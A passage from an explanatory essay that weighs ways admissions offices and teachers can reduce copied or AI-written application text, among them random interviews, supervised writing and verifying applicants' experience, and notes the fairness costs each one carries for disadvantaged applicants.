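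That is an opinion about fairness and does not show that copying has fallen. Structured questions may even make honest answers more similar, because everyone covers the same points in the same order. But they also make it easier for staff to compare answers to the same question. People whose experience does not fit the questions are the most likely to lose out.

Some American universities are asking applicants for less writing. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Removes Universitywide Essay Question for Fall 2027 Applicants* (2026) reports that Cornell has dropped a 350-word essay. 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays* (2026) reports that Georgia Tech and the University of Georgia have dropped additional essays too. Georgia Tech says it wants to simplify the process, so its decision is not evidence that universities are dropping essays because of AI.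 Fewer essays mean fewer false matches, but they also make grades and references count for more. This helps applicants who could not afford an essay coach and hurts those who would have used the essay to explain a bad year.

Interviews make it harder to submit someone else's words. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that business schools are returning to spoken exams, partly because deans worry that students are letting AI think for them. But spoken answers aren't always original either. ETS built AutoSSD because people were reciting scripts in a speaking test. Interviewing all 10,000 applicants for ten minutes each would also take nearly 1,700 hours. And a spoken test could harm non-native speakers and people with speech disabilities or severe anxiety as much as a bad screen could.

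Dickey uses a less demanding version, questioning roughly ten randomly chosen students each week about a problem they have recently solved. Because the selection is random, an interview is not an accusation. The prospect of one may also deter copying. An admissions office could interview a random sample along with the applicants whose matches remained unexplained. The random sample would show how honest applicants perform in the same interview, which staff need to know before they treat a hesitant answer as suspicious.

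Supervised writing is another option because it gives an institution text that it knows the applicant produced alone. Hao recommends combining it with take-home work so that teachers can compare the two. However, applicants who may depend on an AI assistant to write fluent English can't use one under supervision, even if the course would allow it. Unless the institution is testing English, it should compare the content of the two pieces and expect the language to differ.

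Finally, an institution could give less weight to the story and more to facts it can verify, such as a job or a period of volunteering. If two applicants described their hospital work in identical AI-polished sentences, a call to each hospital would settle whether they had done it. This works well for people with formal jobs and cooperative employers, but badly for a refugee whose records were destroyed or a nursing applicant who spent three years looking after a grandmother at home. They need another way to support their accounts, perhaps an interview or a statement from a neighbor or social worker.
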